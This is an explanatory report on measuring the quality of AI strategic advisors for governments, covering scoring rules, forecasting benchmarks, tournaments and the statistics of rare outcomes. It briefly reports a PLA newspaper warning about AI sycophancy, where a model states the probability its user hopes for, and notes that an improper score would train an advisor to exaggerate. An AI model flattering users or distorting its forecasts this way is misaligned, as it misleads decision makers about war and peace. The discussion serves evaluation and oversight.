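# How states can measure the quality of AI strategic advisors when forecasts resolve slowly

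## What an AI strategic advisor does and what makes one good

An AI strategic advisor is an AI system that gives a government forecasts, assessments of other states and recommendations on war, diplomacy and deterrence. Most of the systems that governments have publicly described combine a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose, with software that searches documents and runs simulations. People did this advisory work long before AI. *AI and expertise*, an article on the CIA's website by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot attend a foreign cabinet's meetings or inspect an enemy's missiles, so an intelligence service collects and interprets information for them to reduce uncertainty. A government that delegates some of that interpretation to an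 AI system still has to decide how much weight to give its answers.

Governments have little practice at measuring the quality of strategic advice. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, report that intelligence organisations seldom keep an objective scorecard even for their human analysts. Analysts rarely write numerical probabilities, nobody routinely records how the forecast events turned out, and there may be some unease about what the record would show. Odds given in words can also be misread. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, put the odds of success for the planned Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba at about thirty percent, but wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the phrase expected readers to take it as "not too good", according to *Value of Precision*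 (2017), but Kennedy took it as favourable.

### Forecasts, assessments and recommendations

A forecast is a probability for a future event, such as a 20% chance that two neighbouring states exchange artillery fire before the end of the year. It resolves when the outcome is known and somebody can score the forecast.

An assessment is a claim about how things stand now, usually inside another state, such as whether a rival's leadership thinks its missiles would survive a first strike. The US agencies' judgment in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work four years earlier was an assessment. *Assessing estimative accuracy*, an article on scoring intelligence, counts judgments about existing affairs as estimates alongside predictions. This is reasonable, since an analyst can attach a probability to a hidden fact as easily as to a future one. Unlike a forecast, though, an assessment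 has no date by which its truth will be known. An inspector, a defector or an archive may eventually reveal it, or it may never come out. Published products often mix assessments and forecasts. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), a yearly report from the office that oversees the US agencies, surveys present threats while looking mainly at the next twelve months.

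A recommendation proposes an action, such as reinforcing the border, accepting the ceasefire terms, or keeping quiet. It depends on conditional forecasts (if we reinforce, how likely is an attack?) and on some view of what the government values.

Good forecasts have both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that, for example, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. An advisor can have one without the other. If one border crisis in ten leads to fighting, an advisor that answers 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but does not help identify the dangerous crisis. Good assessments also need both properties, and they must address the right hidden facts, because an accurate count of a rival's tanks is of little use if the rival attacks by sea.

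A recommendation is good if it leads the government to a better decision than it would have made otherwise, which an accurate forecast doesn't always do. Suppose reinforcing a threatened border costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 10 units if an attack comes, so that reinforcing is worthwhile when the chance of attack exceeds 10%. If the general staff already puts the chance at 5%, an advisor's estimate of 2% may well be more accurate, but it doesn't change the decision. An estimate of 30% does, for better or worse. A forecasting score therefore bears on the quality of recommendations only where the forecasts could change a decision, and even then the government never sees what would have happened under the option it rejected.

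### Two scores and a worked example

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. Write N for the number of questions, fᵢ for the probability that the advisor gave to event i, and oᵢ for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect score is zero, and answering 50% to every question earns 0.25. Some tournaments add the squared gap for "no" to the squared gap for "yes", which doubles every score on a two-answer question. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) uses this version. Anyone comparing published scores therefore has to check which version each source uses.

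The log score is the average logarithm of the probability that the advisor gave to what actually happened:

Log score = (1/N) Σ [oᵢ ln fᵢ + (1 − oᵢ) ln(1 − fᵢ)]

It never rises above zero, and closer to zero is better. An advisor that gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

Now let two imaginary advisors, A and B, answer the same four questions about the next six months.

| Question | A | B | Outcome |
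|---|---|---|---|
| Will the two sides sign a ceasefire? | 80% | 95% | Yes |
| Will parliament reject the basing treaty? | 30% | 5% | No |
| Will the rival test a long-range missile? | 60% | 95% | No |
| Will the rival invade its neighbour? | 10% | 1% | No |
| **Brier score** | 0.125 | 0.227 | |
| **Log score** | −0.40 | −0.78 | |

A's squared gaps are 0.04, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.01; B's are 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.9025 and 0.0001. Both advisors leaned the right way on three questions and the wrong way on the missile test, so they tie on a count of correct calls. B was closer on three of the four questions but loses on both scores because of one confident miss. The log score penalizes that miss more heavily, putting B below an advisor that answers 50% throughout (−0.69), while the Brier score keeps B slightly ahead of that advisor. If the missile test had gone ahead, B would have won easily on the Brier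 score, 0.002 against 0.075, which is a good reason not to choose an advisor on four questions.

Both scores are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what it really believes. For the Brier score the proof is short. Suppose the advisor's own estimate is p and it states q. Its expected score on the question is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The advisor cannot change p(1 − p), the uncertainty left in its own estimate. The other term is a penalty for misstating that estimate, and it is zero only when q = p. If B's own estimate for the missile test was 60%, then stating 95% worsened its expected score from 0.24 to 0.36. If a ministry scored the plain gap instead of the squared one, an advisor with an estimate of 60% could expect 0.48 for stating 60% but a better score, 0.40, for stating 100%. Training the advisor on that score would therefore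 teach it to exaggerate.

A single average hides whether calibration or discrimination is at fault, so researchers split the Brier score. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability fₖ into a group of size nₖ, let oₖ be the share of that group's events that happened, and let b be the base rate, the share of all events that happened:

Brier score = b(1 − b) − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − b)² + (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²

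Here b(1 − b) is the score of a forecaster who gives the base rate as the answer to every question. The term after the minus sign is discrimination, and the last term is miscalibration. Mandel and Barnes applied the split to 1,514 forecasts that a strategic intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011 and got 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their main fault was keeping their probabilities closer to 50% than their skill warranted. When Mandel and Barnes pushed every probability outward by a fixed formula, the typical calibration error fell from 12.7% to 4.2%, though they had tuned the formula on the same forecasts. Discrimination can't be repaired this way, because the formula leaves the probabilities in the same order, so a state choosing between advisors should probably care more about discrimination than calibration.

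The same study also shows roughly how much advice goes unscored. About 20% of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, mostly because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough, and roughly 16% of forecasts used only words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. Filling in middling values for each group in turn raised the score to 0.090 and 0.097, so leaving these forecasts out had made the unit look only slightly better.

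### Slow answers and rare disasters

The forecasts in that study ran for about a year at most, but strategy often depends on longer ones. One example of a hard question in Harford (2026), *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, is whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. An advisor that answers in October 2026 won't be scored for more than four years. By then the government will have made most of the decisions that depended on the answer, and will very likely have replaced the model being scored.

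Rare events pose a separate problem, because a forecast about one can resolve quickly and still reveal little about the advisor's quality. Mandel and Barnes quote a forecast that gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Such a question resolves in half a year, and the answer is nearly always no. Suppose one advisor says 10% and another says 1%. If there is no war, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.01 for the first advisor and 0.0001 for the second. If there is a war, the gaps are 0.81 and 0.98. The second advisor can therefore score slightly better every six months until a war comes, which is the case for which the government wanted an advisor. For a single pair of countries, it may take decades to learn which advisor had the odds right.

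A state can score its advisor on hundreds of ordinary questions that resolve quickly. It is much less certain whether skill on those carries over to questions that resolve slowly or concern rare events.

### Why the rival's advisor matters too

The quality of a state's own advisor determines how far the state should trust the advice. Some decisions also depend on outguessing a rival, such as judging whether a bluff will work or who will see a crisis coming first. For those decisions, the state needs to know the gap in quality between its advisor and the rival's. A state can fall behind even as its own advisor gets better, for example if its advisor's Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.15 while the rival's improves from 0.20 to 0.10 on the same questions. The gap is also harder to measure than the quality of one advisor, because an error in measuring either advisor affects the result and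 the state cannot put test questions to the rival's system.

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency had doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology, in part to follow how China and other adversaries use advanced AI (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026).

### What governments have disclosed

In the same speech, Ellis said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human helped write it. Neither account gives an accuracy figure for the report or the projects. Ellis expects AI "coworkers" to help analysts draft key judgments and to compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the profession's rules for sourcing and argument. Comparing a draft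 with those standards tests how well it is argued, but a well-argued judgment can still be wrong. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, has since promised to take "smart risks" and to "course correct" (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026). The agency has to learn of its errors before it can correct them, and errors in strategic judgments take a long time to show.

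In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a contract for Scale AI to develop a US military planning system called Thunderforge. Scale AI would work with Anduril and Microsoft, and the system would serve the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The unit lists "strategic assessment" among the system's uses (quoted in Defense One, 2025). Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that June that the Indo-Pacific Command was about to try Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. The article appeared before the trial, so it contains no results. Scale AI was also helping the Pentagon build benchmark tests for language models in 2024 (The Washington Times, 2025), so the same company has worked on both an AI advisory system and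 tests of AI.

In January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced Agent Network, a project for AI decision support that covers everything from campaign planning to individual strikes. According to a summary by AFCEA, a defence and electronics association, such projects are expected to produce measurable outcomes and iterate rapidly, using failure to speed up learning. That standard suits a targeting tool, which fails often and visibly, but it is harder to apply to a strategic advisor, because the advisor's failures are few and take years to show.

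The evidence for China is more indirect. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Some asked for systems that would predict social unrest and political tensions from news, social media and business data, or would help to set military objectives. Tenders show what the PLA wanted to buy. Most had relatively small budgets, and deadlines of three to six months were common, which suggests that they were experiments. Reuters reviewed research papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish whether all the products they described existed (Taipei Times, 2025).

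Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that in June 2026 the PLA's own newspaper described generative AI as moving rapidly into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. The newspaper also warned that sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users even against the facts, makes strategic miscalculation more likely. In terms of the Brier formula, a sycophantic advisor states the probability q that its user hopes for, and the penalty of (q − p)² shows up only if someone scores the forecasts. The newspaper also insists that humans decide. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 45 articles in 2018 that asserted the commander's final authority over AI-enabled operations, and 153 in 2025. Lim treats the count as evidence of an official position and makes no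 claim about what officers privately believe.

A team at Xi'an Technological University said that a system using the Chinese model DeepSeek evaluated 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a claim that Reuters could not verify, according to Taiwan News. The speed doesn't show that the evaluations were right. China's National University of Defense Technology tested a "digital chief of staff" for battalions against five military experts, with an average of 12 years' service, in a simulated amphibious assault, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, by the Romanian outlet Digi24. The system cut decision time by 43% and recalled vital data with over 90% accuracy under jamming. A leader would learn almost nothing from those figures about whether such a system could judge if a blockade would bring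 the United States into a war.

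## Live forecasting records and how to read their scores

A live forecasting record lists the forecasts that people or AI systems made before anyone knew the outcomes, and what then happened. It is the most direct evidence of forecasting skill that a state can get, because nobody can have looked up the answers. But it is easy to misread, because a score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster.

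### Governments that score their own analysts

Mandel and Barnes scored the forecasts of a Canadian intelligence unit. Its Brier score of 0.074 was far better than the base rate alone would have earned, but the base rate is an easy benchmark to beat. Finding out whether well-read outsiders without access to classified information would have done just as well requires giving them and the unit the same questions.

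IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament in which a team called Good Judgment trained its forecasters, put them in groups that shared knowledge and reasoning, tracked their accuracy and combined their forecasts statistically. The project also produced superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier rounds, although they weren't an intended outcome, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead (recounted in the Hindustan Times). It is less clear how far superforecasters outdo professional intelligence analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, have admitted that imprecise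 wording on its website added to the confusion about a comparison from 2013–2014.

The British government launched its own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a particular date or how far covid rates would fall. An AI strategic advisor would face some of the same questions, so a government with such a platform could enter its AI advisor under the same deadlines as its officials and compare the two directly.

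### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Much of the case that AI has caught up with superforecasters rests on *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2026. The institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems forecast real events before they happen. Half of the 500 questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from published data series such as records of armed conflict, US economic statistics and share prices. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts on events. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%.

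The institute could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. For each system, it estimated how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. That frequency, the one-sided p-value, was 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.14 for Google DeepMind's, and 0.15 and 0.16 for entries from xAI. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a gap real. A higher value isn't evidence that there is no gap, because a p-value of 0.14 would be quite ordinary if DeepMind's system were slightly worse than the superforecasters.

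Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers these the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events, whereas looking up numbers and base rates helps on dataset questions. It says its overall results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

The people in this comparison forecast only once, in July 2024. *The Copier Line*, by a forum author writing as Dominus (2026), recomputes the scores from the benchmark's public data and code. It counts 39 superforecasters, with 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions between them. The AI systems answered entirely different questions, so the institute has to adjust every score for difficulty. It warns that this extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time. It planned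 a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but news searches in early December found no results from it.

Good Judgment, now a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* complains that the institute compared steadily improving machines with two-year-old forecasts from people. It adds that those people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. It also says that teams consistently beat individuals in the research from Good Judgment's original project.

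The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objections deserve to be judged on their merits. The snapshot's age matters less if the difficulty adjustment works. Dominus checked one way the adjustment could fail, which is that people and machines might have faced different mixes of easy and hard market questions, and found that this shifted the expected human score by only 0.0006. However, the snapshot can't show how well superforecasters do now that many use AI for research. The objection about working alone seems even stronger, because a state wants to know whether an AI advisor beats its analysts as they actually work, with colleagues and time to revise, and ForecastBench did not give its superforecasters those conditions.

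### The Metaculus Cup and FutureEval

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs competitions in which people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, so their scores don't have to be compared across years. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won its seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reported. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

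A Cup has only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July, warns that luck plays a large part in every forecasting competition. A forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the recent tournament successes were "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". A high rank in a large field can also mislead. Metaculus (2026) entered a simple AI forecasting bot in the Spring 2026 Cup, and it ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

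FutureEval, another Metaculus competition, has a stricter design. In spring 2026 it had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track records, answered 99 of those questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing what the Pros had said. Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so that luck on the 99 shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team.

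For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Write b for the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened, and r for the probability that the Pros gave to it. The bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b / r)

This is the difference between the two teams' log scores, multiplied by 100. A negative value means the Pros are ahead. For each average, the last column of the table shows the probability the bots would have given to what happened in a single case where the Pros had given it 70%.

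| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability if the Pros gave 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. This means that two equally good teams would end up at least 0.26 points apart, in either direction, 93.5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equally good. The summer interval in the table is an estimate derived from the p-value, assuming that errors follow a bell curve, and it is wider than the spring interval. The summer gap is the smallest yet, but the data are also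 consistent with a modest lead for either team.

These results weaken Good Judgment's case somewhat. The company cited the Pros' large leads on Metaculus, but those leads date from 2024 and 2025. The Pros of 2026 forecast in real time and could talk to each other, yet the gap between them and the best bots was still small enough to be noise. People did better in the individual rankings, where four of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot in the summer (nine had in the spring). The comparison also depends on which bots a government is considering. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the best bots had been two years earlier.

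### The consensus baseline

An advisor that matches the best human forecasters may still tell a government nothing it couldn't read on a public website. The consensus baseline is the score a forecaster would earn by repeating the market price or crowd forecast. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so repeating it takes no skill. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

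The formula for the expected Brier score, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², shows why subtracting the baseline helps. Let p now be the true probability of an event given the available information, q the advisor's forecast and m the market price. The market's expected score has m in place of q, so subtracting it from the advisor's leaves

(q − p)² − (m − p)²

The uncertainty that nobody could have removed, p(1 − p), cancels out. The remainder is negative if the advisor's forecast was closer to the true probability than the market's.

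If an event has a true probability of 30%, the market price is 20% and an advisor says 28%, the expected scores are 0.2104 for the advisor and 0.2200 for the price. Both look mediocre, although the advisor has corrected most of the market's error. If an event has a true probability of 1% and the advisor copies a market price of 1%, its expected score is an excellent 0.0099, although it has added nothing. Because scores depend on how hard the questions are, it means little that the Canadian analysts' 0.074 is better than the 0.083 that superforecasters scored on ForecastBench's market questions. Those questions were evidently hard, since the market price scored 0.100 on them, and nobody knows what a market would have scored on the Canadian ones.

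On market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, using the market price on the day the forecasts were due. It converts the difference, d, to the index 100 × (1 − √(C + d)), where C is the market's average Brier score over all the questions. A higher index is better. Dominus calculated the index that a forecaster who only copied the market would get in August 2026, when C was 0.0769.

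| Forecaster | Brier score minus the market's | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the price shown, ten days old | +0.0076 | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

Dominus then tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because an entry with no edge still has a 2.5% chance of looking better than the market on an ordinary 95% interval. About 90 entries were close enough to the market that their true edge could have been zero, so about two of them should look better by luck alone. Two did before the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

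Dominus argues that it is fair to test these two without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who earned their reputation in other tournaments. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its high rank on this leaderboard, which was based partly on the same outcomes.

The test also compared forecasters with a market price ten days newer than the one they were shown. Those ten days of news had improved the price's average Brier score from 0.0843 to 0.0767. The institute's justification is that entrants with search tools can look up the newer price. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 score better than they would have by copying the older price, though some of those will have been lucky. About half the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which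 leaves even a very good forecaster little room to improve on them. The analysis therefore shows that most entries added nothing to the price, but it can't rule out that a few did.

Comparing index values across dates can also mislead. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The index fell for everyone because the average market score C rose by more than a third as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' difference from the market's score stayed at −0.0173.

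Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test of an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system did only as well as the market, and its written reasoning for one meeting included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 cut, according to Good Judgment, superforecasters put the probability at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but the gain on one question is tiny, because a 92% forecast of an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.0064, where 0 is perfect.

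A state should care more about an advisor's edge over the consensus than about its raw score, mainly because a rival state can read the same market prices. If both governments' advisors repeat Polymarket's prices, neither government gains an advantage, however good the scores look. The edge also determines whether the advice could change a decision, since officials can look up the consensus themselves.

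A second reason concerns questions that no market covers. ForecastBench ran its own baseline models twice on identical questions, with and without the market price. Their median index was 68.1 with the price, which is lower than they would have scored by copying it. Without the price they scored 51.5, when answering 50% every time would have scored 50. These were plain models with no access to news, so specialised systems should do much better. But a ministry that wants advice on a rival cabinet's secret deliberations will rarely find a market price to give the model. It would be sensible to test an advisor with the price, to see whether it improves on the market's forecast, and without it, to see how well it forecasts alone.

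### What trading profits prove

Trading tests a forecaster against the consensus, with money at stake. A trader who holds contracts until they resolve makes money, on average, only by buying when the price is too low or selling when it is too high. The start-up FutureSearch bets on Kalshi, a US prediction market, when its AI disagrees with the market price. Hindustan Times reported in September that FutureSearch's portfolio, initially worth $100,000, had grown by 6% since June. It also reported that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

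Profits like these are useful evidence because the trader can't have seen the outcomes of bets about the future, and a trader who just copied the market price would have no reason to bet. But a trader chooses which questions to bet on, while an advisor has to answer the ones its government asks. Some profits may also come from reacting to news a few minutes before everyone else, which is little use to a foreign ministry planning for next year.

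Survivorship bias distorts the picture further, because people who lose their stake seldom announce it and journalists seldom write about them. If prices are fair and a trader has no skill, the chance of multiplying a stake K times is at most 1/K, whatever the betting strategy. Going from $35 to $1.94 million multiplies the stake about 55,000 times. Luck would be a very poor explanation if an observer had picked out that one trader in advance. But if a million unskilled people tried it with the boldest possible bets, up to 18 of them could be expected to succeed. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* puts the number of Kalshi and Polymarket users in the millions, though presumably few of them stake everything repeatedly. Preseen's system also came third in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which makes skill more plausible than it would be for an unknown trader.

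The 6% gain is much weaker evidence by itself. Someone with no skill could put a whole portfolio into a contract at 94 cents. If the price is fair, the portfolio has a 94% chance of growing by about 6% and otherwise loses everything. FutureSearch may not have done this, but a reader can't tell skill from that gamble by the percentage alone. A government weighing a vendor's profits should therefore ask for every bet from every account, including the losing accounts, with the stakes and prices.

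Trading profits may also become a worse measure of forecasting accuracy as AI systems trade more. Veniamin Veselovsky, one of Preseen's founders, told the Straits Times that AI systems would soon dominate the consumer prediction markets. If he is right, market prices will reflect the best AI forecasts. An advisor's profits and its measured edge over consensus would shrink even if its forecasts were as accurate as before.

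### What the questions are about

All these records consist mostly of questions that resolve within months and that anyone can research from public sources. FutureEval covers geopolitics and nuclear risk among many other subjects, but typical questions from spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. The Metaculus Cup has a four-month horizon. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* observed that ForecastBench's resolved questions skew towards the shortest horizons and towards dataset questions. Its market questions also include sports, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup.

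Most of these questions have low stakes, and few people have a reason to hide the answers. Tesla doesn't try to mislead forecasters about its deliveries the way a government preparing an attack tries to mislead foreign intelligence. An advisor could excel at collecting and weighing honest public information and still be easy to deceive.

Ordinary questions also don't test the conditional forecasts on which recommendations depend. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, accepts that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. But AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told the blog that they expected this skill to improve gradually and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Good forecasters can also make the same kind of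 error across a whole subject. According to the same post, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems, that year.

Good Judgment has called for a new contest in which public and private decision makers nominate questions with a range of time horizons and forecasters keep updating their answers. The questions would be closer to those a government asks, but the long-range ones would still resolve slowly.

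## What a few slow and rare outcomes can prove

Even if a government chooses its questions well, hundreds or thousands of ordinary ones must usually resolve before it can say that one advisor is better than another. For questions about war between two particular states, waiting for enough to resolve can take longer than either state has existed.

### Separating two advisors

A ministry can compare two advisors by asking them the same questions and subtracting one's Brier score from the other's on each question. The true average difference is d, and the standard deviation, s, measures how much the differences vary from question to question. Over n independent questions, the measured average typically differs from d by about s/√n, the standard error, because of chance.

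By the usual 5% standard, the measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as real. The ministry also wants a good chance of noticing a real difference. For an 80% chance, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, so d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√n. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

If s is 0.15 and the true difference is 0.01, the ministry needs about 1,760 questions. If it finds 50 relevant questions a year, collecting them will take about 35 years.

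| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed | Years at 50 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 1.4 |
| 0.02 | 441 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 | 35 |
| 0.005 | 7,056 | 141 |

A difference of 0.01 matters, because an advisor that is ten percentage points off on every question scores only that much worse than one that always states the true probability.

The value of 0.15 for s is an assumption, but it is close to the value from a real comparison. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of an AI forecaster tested at the start-up FutureSearch on 500 questions. The version that first broke each question into smaller ones did better, scoring 0.132 against 0.141. When the team randomly redrew 500 questions from the same set 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, that version stayed ahead in 94.4% of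 the draws, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.13. Both versions used the same model for the final forecast, so advisors from different companies would probably disagree more.

Nikos Bosse, the paper's lead author, had earlier run a simulation for the Metaculus Journal in which a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probabilities, competed against noisier ones. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test detected the difference less than half the time. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments.

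A ministry could shorten the wait by asking more questions. The FutureSearch team had AI agents write 1,499 questions in under a week, all due to resolve within about three months. Roughly 350 of them concerned international security, Gaza diplomacy or Iran's nuclear programme, so five such rounds would supply the 1,760. But all of these questions would be short-range, and many would depend on the same events.

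The formula assumes independent questions. The FutureSearch set had 121 questions about Gaza diplomacy, and if talks collapse, the more pessimistic advisor gains on many of them at once. Suppose questions come in groups of m about the same crisis, and ρ is the correlation between the score differences within a group. The number of questions needed then grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the ministry needs about 4,940 questions, or 99 years' worth. Writing more questions about the same crisis soon stops helping, because one crisis can never count for more than 1/ρ independent questions, which is five in this example.

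### A war that one advisor thinks three times as likely

Suppose one advisor puts the chance of war between two rival states at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one war is 26% under the first estimate and 60% under the second. A government would want to know which estimate is right before deciding how much to spend on defence.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome favours one advisor over another. It is the probability one advisor gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. A war multiplies the odds in favour of the 3% advisor by 3, while a peaceful year multiplies the odds in favour of the 1% advisor by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. Taking natural logarithms turns these multiplications into sums, measured in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or 3.00 nats.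 The total evidence in nats equals the difference between the two advisors' log scores, added up over the years.

| | Peaceful year | Year with a war |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the 1% advisor | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| Brier score of the 3% advisor | 0.0009 | 0.9409 |
| Evidence | 0.020 nats for 1% | 1.099 nats for 3% |

If 3% is right, the average evidence for it from one pair of states in one year is

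0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.013 nats

At that rate, it takes about 228 pair-years to reach 20 to 1. If 1% is right, each pair-year adds an average of 0.0092 nats of evidence, so it takes about 325 pair-years.

These are averages, and real histories would vary a lot. If the true rate were 3%, the evidence after 228 pair-years would have a 53% chance of favouring the right advisor by at least 20 to 1, which would take at least seven wars. It would have an 18% chance of still favouring the wrong advisor.

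Watching twenty pairs of states would cut the observation time needed from 228 years to about eleven, but only if wars broke out independently and the advisors disagreed in the same way about every pair. A war between two alliances involves many pairs at once, so it is closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

The disagreement barely affects the advisors' Brier scores while peace lasts. The 1% advisor leads by 0.0008 on each peaceful year, and if the ministry averages that question with 50 ordinary ones, the lead shrinks to 0.000016. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a forum post by a competitive forecaster, warns that on a small set of questions, a score that gives rare events more weight rewards people who confidently rule them out.

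### Judging advisors only on disasters

After a war, picking the advisor that predicted it is a bad way to choose one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. Honest forecasters will look bad, because even a perfect forecaster gives low probabilities to most unlikely events that later happen.

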